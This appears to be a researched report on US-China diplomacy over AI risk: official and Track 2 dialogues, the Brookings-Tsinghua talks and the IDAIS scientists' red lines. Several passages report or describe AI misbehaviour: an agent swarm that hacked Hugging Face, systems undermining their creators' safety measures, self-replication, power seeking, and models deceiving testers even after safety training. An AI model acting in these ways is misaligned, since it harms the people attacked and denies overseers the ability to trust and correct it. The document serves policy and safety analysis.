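# Official and unofficial diplomacy on AI risk: how government-to-government AI safety dialogues are built and why they stall

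## Official and unofficial dialogue, and the parts of a working channel

Diplomacy on AI risk is the effort by governments to reduce the cross-border dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through talks. These dangers include cyberattacks, help for people trying to make biological weapons, military accidents, and systems that their operators cannot stop. Some of this diplomacy happens at large summits, but the most important talks are between the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no second meeting followed. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue. Throughout this period, scientists, retired generals and former diplomats from both countries kept meeting unofficially, far more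 often than the governments did.

Mistrust is one well-known reason that talks endorsed by both leaders produce so little. Another is how the talks are set up: who attends, what they know, what they can promise, and whether anyone has to come back.

### The technology on the table

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, a tester might have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or measure how much it helps a novice who wants to make a pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, is at least a partial example. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert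 system for AI safety* attributes the hack to an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents.

Observers disagree about whether Chinese officials will discuss loss of control at all. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, holds that Chinese regulators care mainly about what AI systems publish, and that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI have better prospects. But the China analyst Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, points to a catalogue of AI risks, issued in 2025 by two bodies under China's internet regulator, that focuses significantly on extreme risks, including loss of human control. Both can be right if the technical bodies worry about loss of control and the people who run delegations do not, or do not yet.

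Nuclear talks were simpler than AI talks because the American and Soviet governments owned their missiles, employed the people who designed them, and could promise to build fewer. Nobody can count copies of an AI model the way satellites can count missile silos. Private firms also own the frontier models that the US government would be negotiating about, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls a first for a technology of this importance. The experts work in small teams inside those firms. The main federal testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has access to models because five companies agreed to provide it. Trump's executive order of June 2026 left that arrangement voluntary. As GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* explains, the order rejects mandatory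 licensing and directs agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

So an American negotiator who offers pre-release testing is offering something that others control. The government does have some power over AI companies. According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But it is hard to see how a power to exclude foreigners would help carry out a promise made to them. China's regulator has more control, since it already runs mandatory registration and pre-deployment testing. For most of the past five years, according to Sheehan, those tests screened for politically unwelcome content. A Chinese negotiator could therefore promise testing, but perhaps not yet tests for the safety risks a dialogue would cover.

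### Track 1, Track 2 and the half step between

Track 1 means talks between serving officials who speak for their governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts, scientists and former officials, who cannot make commitments for a government. William Davidson, a psychiatrist, and Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, introduced these terms in *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (1981), which discussed how Americans and Russians might talk constructively.

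In Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) classes any meeting where officials join the experts as Track 1.5. In practice, the two sides may not send the same mix of people. Chinese government agencies and local authorities attended the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, but the only American participant named in MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) is the Asia Society, a private organisation. "Unofficial" also means something different in each country. China's foreign ministry relies heavily on outside institutes for its AI expertise, and a former vice foreign minister is honorary dean of one of them, at Tsinghua University. A Chinese professor in a Track 2 dialogue may therefore be much closer to policymaking than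 an American counterpart.

Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology who joined several of these unofficial meetings in the summer of 2026, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that participants can speak more candidly because nobody expects a public consensus. Some groups do aim for one. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) is a text agreed after four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing, the eighth round in that series.

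Speaking openly about AI is risky because the technology has military uses. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, warns that participants could reveal how to build more dangerous systems or how advanced a country's or developer's systems are. It also lists many safer subjects, including lessons from testing and outside audits, red lines that developers should not cross, and the technical detail of tests for whether a model could evade oversight.

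The field is small but growing. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, had counted 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries, not only the United States. He cites the figure for expert talks that raised AI safety risks in the two years after Geneva, but does not say what a meeting needs in order to qualify. As of spring 2024, there had been eight AI-focused dialogues since 2022, including Track 1.5 dialogues, and only two dealt mainly with the safety of frontier models. The two counts may not measure the same thing. By comparison, the United States and China alone had more than 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects.

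### How ideas get from one track to the other

Transfer is the movement of ideas or wording from unofficial talks into government policy, and it is the main reason to hold Track 2 talks. The classic example comes from the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American participants argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more warheads to overcome the other's defences. Their Soviet colleagues found this perverse because they saw nothing wrong with defence, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still saying much the same to President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which rests on the American argument. The scientists' share of the credit is debatable, since missile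 defence was also expensive and did not work very well. But Soviet scientists with access to their leaders had heard the argument years before negotiators had to respond to it.

The simplest route from unofficial talks to governments is a briefing, in which participants go home and tell officials what they heard. Ideas can also start inside a government, which tests them in unofficial meetings, where a rejection does less harm. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that the US side floated ideas in Track 2 meetings about the level and topics of renewed talks, then took them back into formal channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restore the military dialogue.

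People carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Henry Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings as a Harvard professor in the 1960s and was President Richard Nixon's national security adviser when Nixon signed the missile treaty. Moves from government into unofficial diplomacy are easy to find today. Beran, for instance, was about to take over the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations when she spoke to KPBS. These moves give Track 2 people who know how a government approves proposals, though that knowledge becomes outdated.

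Unofficial talks can also supply wording that American and Chinese experts have already argued over in both languages, which spares negotiators some of the work and risk. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, credits years of such talks with making possible the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, likewise states that Track 2 declarations informed later official negotiations. Shanahan is a good source on what the experts discussed, but he is less reliable on why the two presidents agreed, since officials could have arrived at the same statement on their own.

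Many ideas from unofficial dialogues never reach government. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* observes that the American researchers who join Track 2 talks and the people who brief congressional committees on AI belong to largely separate circles. Xu and Sun found that the talks included too few scientists and company representatives, and too many foreign-policy and military specialists.

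Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks with China, and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The evidence is limited because Kimmel found all thirteen people through his own contacts and referrals. Still, either the Track 2 group underestimates how easily negotiations fail or the former officials overestimate it, and an unofficial proposal has to persuade people with the former officials' experience before it can enter official talks.

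### What an official channel needs

A channel is a standing arrangement for two governments to communicate, with named offices on each side. A working channel has seven parts, which build on each other roughly in this order: a mandate from the leaders, a lead agency, a matching counterpart, an agreed scope, technical staff, a first deliverable, and a rule for the next meeting.

The mandate comes first because agencies need permission to discuss a sensitive technology with a rival, and because the diplomats who conduct the talks cannot give orders to the rest of the government. Asia Society notes that China's foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the planning commission, the internet regulator or the army. The talks stop when the mandate lapses. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the White House remained unenthusiastic about the AI dialogue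 after Trump returned to office, and officials focused on chip export controls. Expert exchanges continued but could not replace the official talks.

Each government then needs someone to lead the dialogue, which means convening the delegation, answering the other side's letters and settling disputes among domestic agencies. Without a lead, each agency arrives with its own agenda. The choice of lead also determines what the meeting is about. In 2024 China chose the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the American side came to discuss national security and technology.

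A lead agency needs a counterpart that can act on what it says. Sheehan matches Chinese bodies to topics: the internet regulator for mandatory testing, the planning commission for general AI policy, the science ministry for the technology's direction, and the foreign ministry for multilateral governance. He also notes that the people best placed to engage with Americans often have little power, while those with power often have little experience with foreigners or little interest in gaining it. If the match is wrong, a specialist in model testing could spend two days talking to a diplomat who can only record what is said. Both governments also keep testing expertise and decision-making authority in different institutions.

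Scope means a list of both what the two sides will discuss and what they will leave to other meetings. Without one, according to a Chinese analysis in China-US Focus, AI talks turn into arguments about sanctions and technology restrictions and stay there. Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic channels that already handle them. A clear agenda can still hide a disagreement. Chinese researchers say that serious safety assessment requires access to the model being assessed. They are right on the technical point, but in Washington this can easily sound like a request for American technology.

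Technical specialists can keep working between meetings and across a change of government, which gives the next administration something to inherit. Generalists leave behind a readout, which is a government's own summary of a meeting. Asia Society goes further and blames the end of the Geneva channel primarily on its reliance on generalists from the diplomatic and national security staffs. That seems too strong, because a new president who did not want the talks could have dropped them even if specialists had been involved.

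The first deliverable should be small and verifiable. Otherwise the agencies have nothing to do after the delegations go home. An overly ambitious deliverable can be worse than none. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

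A rule for when to meet next keeps the two sides from having to negotiate each time over whether to meet at all, when that month's events could affect the decision. The 1972 missile treaty required a joint commission to convene at least twice a year. The new AI dialogue began with looser language. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On September 20, he announced that the dialogue existed and said the next meeting could come in two months.

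### A channel is not yet a process

Two governments can have a channel and get nothing from it. During the Chinese spy balloon incident of 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line the two militaries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. The line had an office at each end, but no one on the Chinese side had both the authority and the willingness to answer.

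A process is more demanding than a channel because it requires repeated work that produces decisions, and agencies that then carry them out. Asia Society uses the same two terms, and argues that endorsement by leaders yields only a channel unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through. A process exists, however modest, if some office in either capital does something differently after the delegations go home because of the meeting.

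Sometimes one or both governments don't want a process. Kimmel points out that each side may have reasons to talk and do nothing. A dialogue gives them something to include in an otherwise fractious summit document, makes a government look responsible, and can stall binding rules. A channel is enough for any of those purposes, and a process would get in the way.

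## The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI and national security

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. That was more than four years before the official meeting in Geneva. By February 2026 the two teams had met fourteen times, under three American administrations.

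Much of what is public about the dialogue comes from its members, who described it at a webinar transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks while at Brookings, traced the idea to about 2018. AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, and the two governments had little contact on the subject. Meserole worried that each might build up its military AI because it misread the other. He also thought new norms would spread more easily if they started with the two leading powers, as he believes they did with nuclear weapons.

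Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, dates the proposal to July 2019. After experts from around the world discussed AI at a Tsinghua security forum, Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about a dialogue between the two countries. Fu led the Chinese team. According to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, her American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official for part of Biden's term, later took over the American team. The work has had private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest founded.

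### Who attends, and what stays private

The delegations mix former officials with scholars and a few people from industry. Speakers and moderators at the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, included Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic, Jackie Kerr of the Pentagon's National Defense University, and Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CISS, 2024). In Munich in February 2025, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force co-chaired the session on terminology, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). The Chinese side has a pool of more than 20 experts, who do not all travel to every round but meet among themselves between rounds.

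The teams meet in third countries, and they met by video during the pandemic. They held four rounds between February 2024 and February 2025, but did not hold the next until November 2025. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, describe a more regular schedule of two rounds a year, even when relations were at their lowest. Xiao told the webinar that new sanctions sometimes make the dialogue harder to hold.

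Both teams agreed at the start to stay out of public view. Meserole remembered that a few years passed before they published anything about the dialogue, but Fu and Allen described it in a magazine article in December 2020, so its existence was not hidden for long. The teams still keep private who argued what. CISS's notices name the chairs and topics, and attribute conclusions only to the experts as a group. One reason is to let participants speak candidly. Another, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, is that discretion might help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

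Both teams keep in touch with their governments. Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. That would make the talks a Track 1.5 dialogue by Xu and Sun's definition, though the organisers call them Track 2.

### How the teams work

The organisers choose topics together and try to discuss each one before governments have settled their positions on it. Two American members, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, explained why in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman, a former official, said that people in government have no time for a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study of every question. Outsiders can also try out ideas that both governments remain free to disown. The teams began with how autonomous weapons identify targets and comply with international law. By 2025 they had moved on to misuse of AI by terrorists and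 other non-state groups, loss of control over AI, and how to rank AI risks in tiers.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most valuable ones dealt with failure modes, the ways AI systems go wrong. If American planners believe that the Chinese military does not understand how its AI could fail and is fielding it without safeguards, they have a reason to skip safeguards themselves to avoid falling behind. Chinese planners who believe the same about the American military have the same reason. A memo showing that the other side's experts understand the failures weakens that reason, but it cannot show that the experts' knowledge reaches the people who buy and deploy the weapons.

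The teams soon found that they lacked a common vocabulary, so each team defined the terms separately, drawing on its own government's publications where it could, and then they compared the results. They chose parallel definitions over shared ones, though they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work. China Daily quotes Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, as saying the aim was "understanding why we define things differently".

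Xiao and Zhu claim a consensus on 25 terms, but this is hard to reconcile with two separate sets of definitions. Perhaps the teams agreed only on which terms to define. Xiao and Zhu acknowledge that the two sides still differed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. This is a serious gap in talks about weapons, because a limit on autonomous weapons cannot work until both sides know which weapons it covers.

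The teams also use crisis scenarios, partly because there are few real cases of military AI to study. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with short hypotheticals meant to get people away from their scripts. The two sides took turns writing these, and their different choices showed what each feared most. Later, at in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. In one type of game, an AI-enabled mistake during a conventional war threatens to escalate the fighting. Schneider wrote these scenarios so that players could not tell which country had made the mistake.

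Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. Schneider chose accidents for the games because neither country wants one, which makes this weaker evidence of agreement. Players might agree much less in a game about a government that deliberately uses an AI weapon and gains from it. Schneider said the games also exposed disagreements and misperceptions, but she did not tell the webinar what they were.

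After a round, the teams report to their governments, but Xiao and Zhu do not name the departments that receive the summaries. More is known about the briefings of another Track 2 group, which works on military AI and met in Thailand in May 2024. Its American members met Pentagon policy and technology officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have also tried to advise on the official talks. In Bali, a month after the Geneva meeting, they held a session on the government dialogue and concluded that it should focus on shared concerns and include more technical exchange.

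### What the teams have published

The main publications are these:

- Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, described the first three rounds and called for common norms on AI.
- *Laying the groundwork*, which Brookings published weeks before the Geneva meeting, lists points of agreement. AI weapons should follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
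- Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American team's definitions. The first batch covers weapons, autonomy, and command and control. The team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, mostly about risk and escalation.
- The Chinese team's definitions are in separate reports, which include CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). For the second of these the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and each defined nine.
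- Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offers a way to analyse military crises that AI sets off. Members of both delegations respond to her.
- Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, collect five essays by the Chinese team on safety, wider cooperation, the two countries' paths to human-level AI, military uses and disinformation.

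The American glossary defines "existential risk" much more broadly than many people do. The term often refers to the risk of human extinction or something close to it, but the American team also includes any event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, even temporarily. A Chinese negotiator who assumed the usual meaning would misjudge what the American team was worried about. Brookings states that none of the definitions is official, so the glossary does not show what the US government means by the term.

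Sisson's paper comes closest to a proposal. She divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can start with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use an AI system provocatively. Governments would normally tackle the most probable and most harmful cases first, but Sisson notes that no accepted method exists for estimating the probabilities. She therefore suggests either counting the foreseeable scenarios for each kind of system or starting with the systems closest to deployment.

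Kahl writes that verification would be very difficult because a drone that runs AI software looks the same from outside as one that does not, and an inspection close enough to tell them apart could expose military secrets. He prefers steps that neither side would regret, such as giving notice of exercises with drone swarms and setting standard procedures for communicating when an AI system does something unintended. Sun Chenghao of CISS doubts that such technical measures can last without political trust. He also warns that "human control" is often a formality, because the operator approves the machine's choice with little real chance to intervene.

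### What reached the governments

The most prominent claim that the talks influenced official diplomacy concerns the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar that the teams had already found common ground on human control, and that they were proud when the presidents endorsed it. Forrest went further and credited the glossary. That seems unlikely, since the teams' agreement on nuclear decisions appeared in print months before the glossary.

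Brookings published the teams' position before the presidents announced theirs, and Xiao and Zhu had already reported that summaries were going to both governments. Officials could therefore have known about the idea, but nothing in the documents shows that they used it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each government already favoured human control for its own reasons, and that they had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. If they are right, the dialogue might still have helped by showing each government that the other was likely to agree, though that would be a smaller contribution than supplying the idea and harder to prove.

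Members of other dialogues make similar claims. An American in the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit without Track 2 talks, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, but it is an anonymous participant's assessment of their own work.

The official meeting in Geneva is evidence on the other side. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times by then, yet Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" and badly prepared. Whatever the teams had learned about preparing such a meeting either did not reach the organisers or did not change what they did. The American participants' access to government may also have weakened since then. Members of the Thailand group said they reached government by going to see old colleagues, and many of Kahl's old colleagues left office with Biden.

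Some of this uncertainty comes from the format. Because the talks are unofficial, a government can disown anything the teams discuss, and it can also adopt one of their ideas without saying where it came from.

### Interest without trust

Hass and Edelman spoke in Geneva in mid-2026, just after Edelman had shared a stage with Xiao at a UN conference on AI and security. Edelman described the dialogue as based on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Neither government trusts the other on AI, but both fear that AI could draw them into an accidental conflict and that terrorists or criminals could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

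This describes the governments fairly, but the participants in the talks depend on trust and work hard to build it. Meserole listed dinners and side conversations among the most useful things the organisers provided, and thought it fortunate that the members had met in person before the pandemic moved the talks online. Xiao lists trust between the experts as one of the dialogue's achievements.

The dialogue's survival is also weaker evidence of government interest than Edelman's account implies. Private foundations have paid for it, so Washington and Beijing have had to do little more than allow it. Stronger evidence would be either government asking the teams to study a question and then acting on the answer.

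The talks are still well attended. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports more than 30 participants in Dubai in November 2025, and CISS (2026) reports more than 40 in Munich three months later. Participants in both rounds discussed what "loss of control" means. Hass describes progress as jagged, with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and others that achieve a lot.

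### A dialogue that publishes its conclusions

By contrast, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) names all 24 delegates, including Xiao, and makes recommendations that both sides accept. On AI, the delegates propose that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They want official talks on compatible methods for testing models, which they consider more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. They also want leading AI companies and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control.

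The digital economy delegates also ran into the vocabulary problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and does not match what Americans mean by "AI security". The delegates noted the difference in a few sentences and recommended more work on it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams later responded to the problem by giving two definitions side by side.

An official can copy a sentence from the consensus text into a negotiating draft, and anyone can check in a few years whether the governments followed its recommendations. But every delegate has to be able to sign every sentence, and the text makes no recommendation about AI in nuclear or battlefield decisions. It also covers semiconductors and rare earths. An American official who likes the proposal on testing may not want to cite a document that also recommends looser controls on some chips.

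The Brookings and Tsinghua teams can discuss a war between their countries and leave a disagreement unresolved. But they give officials less to formally accept or reject, and the public few ways to judge whether the talks are worth holding. They have had one practical advantage in including Sellitto, who works for a company that builds frontier models. None of the eight Americans on the digital economy delegation worked for such a company, though their text urges both governments to bring AI companies and more technical experts into official talks.

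### Are the Chinese participants independent?

A common objection to all these dialogues is that the Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Fu was a vice foreign minister and chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) describes another AI dialogue, in which the Chinese delegation included a former ambassador to Washington and a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet. On this view, Americans who think they are exchanging ideas with scholars are talking to the Chinese government, which learns from them and promises nothing in return.

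A former senior US official in the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that someone at every meeting probably has the job of collecting information on the Americans, and that this is fine because the Americans want to pass information on. A report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster. A professor with no government contacts is a poor messenger if the purpose is to make Chinese leaders understand how an AI weapon could start a war by accident.

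The argument is weaker when applied to what the Americans learn from the Chinese. When a Chinese scholar endorses human control of weapons, the Americans cannot easily tell a personal conviction from an official line. They also have less to check it against. Schneider noted in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. And relying on China's intelligence service to pass on messages is safe only if the Americans reveal no more than they intend to.

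The Chinese members have ties to the state but do not agree on everything. At the webinar, Lu said he did not believe that current methods would lead to human-level AI, while Xiao described a fierce debate in China in which some scientists strongly believe that they will. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) criticizes Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the new official dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it. Xiao's criticism is mild, and she also has plenty of criticism for Washington, but a government spokesperson would be unlikely to say the same about Beijing.

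The American delegation also includes people with institutional ties, such as a researcher from a Pentagon university and an executive from a company with a commercial stake in AI policy. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* advises organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise, trust may suffer when a participant's institution acts against the views he or she expressed during the dialogue.

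## The scientists' meetings: the International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings at which scientists from China, North America and Europe write joint statements about the most extreme risks from AI. Participants sign their names to public demands, most of them addressed to governments, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams do not disclose who argued what. IDAIS participants have met five times since October 2023, in England, China and Italy but never in the United States.

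Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the next three statements. The Safe AI Forum organises the series, and its staff also publish research on US-China AI policy.

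### From Ditchley Park to London

The scientists first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before governments gathered for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In IDAIS (2023), they asked governments to register every model above a set capability level, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, and said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The registration requirement covered open-source copies, but this would be very hard to enforce because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without telling the authorities.

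In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed five specific red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The scientists now wanted governments to register large training runs as well as models, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories included ByteDance's head of research, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Fu Ying. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to company heads such as Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic, though that did not commit them to anything.

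The Venice meeting in September 2024 had the Berggruen Institute as a partner, which has also helped pay for the Brookings and Tsinghua talks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains proposals for governments, developers and researchers:

- National AI safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response.
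- Developers whose models passed certain capability thresholds would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe.
- Governments and philanthropists would fund research into verification, so that a state could check a developer's safety claims and perhaps, one day, another state's.

The scientists presented all this to a group of policymakers the next day, according to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, found the statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. That is a fair criticism of the Venice text on its own, though the signatories did refer readers to the Beijing red lines. The safety case requirement is a bigger problem, because the signatories wrote that the science needed to control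 such advanced systems does not exist yet. A developer might therefore be unable to write an honest safety case, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that earlier statements had treated the dangers as largely in the future. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, however, the signatories wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety measures. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe from the start. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that they again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

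The 2026 London meeting, the latest so far, dealt mainly with the misuse of AI by people. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a call for states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to coordinate on prevention. The scientists warned that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities now limited to states. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the challenges ahead. The change of subject may reflect events, or a judgement that governments are readier to discuss criminals and terrorists than loss of control over AI.

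Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but none of the signatories at the first four meetings listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google or Meta. Several leading figures in CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions, have signed IDAIS statements. IDAIS names no serving American official in its descriptions of the scientists' briefings for officials. Senior people in China have received the statements in person, but as far as IDAIS has disclosed, the statements have reached Washington mostly as written text.

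Agreement is also easier when the organisers choose who attends, and most people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme AI risks already believe in them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has signed none of the first four statements. He blames recent AI security incidents mainly on engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) acknowledges that experts in Athens did not reach full consensus on specific red lines when they discussed a wider range, which included autonomous weapons and human rights.

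### The five red lines

Most of the Beijing lines prohibit an ability, so a developer can cross one before any harm occurs. For these lines, one successful test proves that a system has crossed the line, but even a hundred failed tests don't prove that it hasn't, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

Under the line on autonomous replication or improvement, no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build a new system of similar ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. Testers can already check for copying by putting a model in a closed network, giving it access to its own files and a second server, and seeing whether it installs a working copy there. Self-improvement is harder to test, because people use AI systems to help develop new ones, and the scientists did not say how much human involvement is enough.

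The statement's rule on weapons is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Testers can measure the increase by comparing people who use a model with people who have only the internet. But the statement sets no figure for "substantially". The most realistic experiment would have novices try to make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody should run that experiment, so testers have to rely on harmless substitutes.

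Under the cyberattack line, no system should be able to cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm by carrying out a cyberattack on its own. This line is probably the easiest to test, because testers can build a realistic practice network and see whether an attack works. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may already have crossed it, depending on whether the damage counts as serious.

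The red line on power seeking is that no system should take actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence. It has no agreed test, mostly because of the word "unduly". An AI agent that runs a business for its owner has to acquire money, customers and passwords to do the job, so someone has to decide when it has acquired too much.

Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. If a system can do this, the results of all the other tests can't be trusted, because a model that deceives well looks like an honest one to testers. IAPS cites research in which deceptive language models stayed deceptive even after researchers applied existing safety techniques.

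The Shanghai AI Laboratory has made a serious attempt to turn lines of this kind into tests. In July 2025, it published a framework written with Concordia AI and evaluated 18 leading models against it. Concordia AI's list of the risks covered includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception, but not power seeking. One laboratory's tests are also not the same as agreed tests. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

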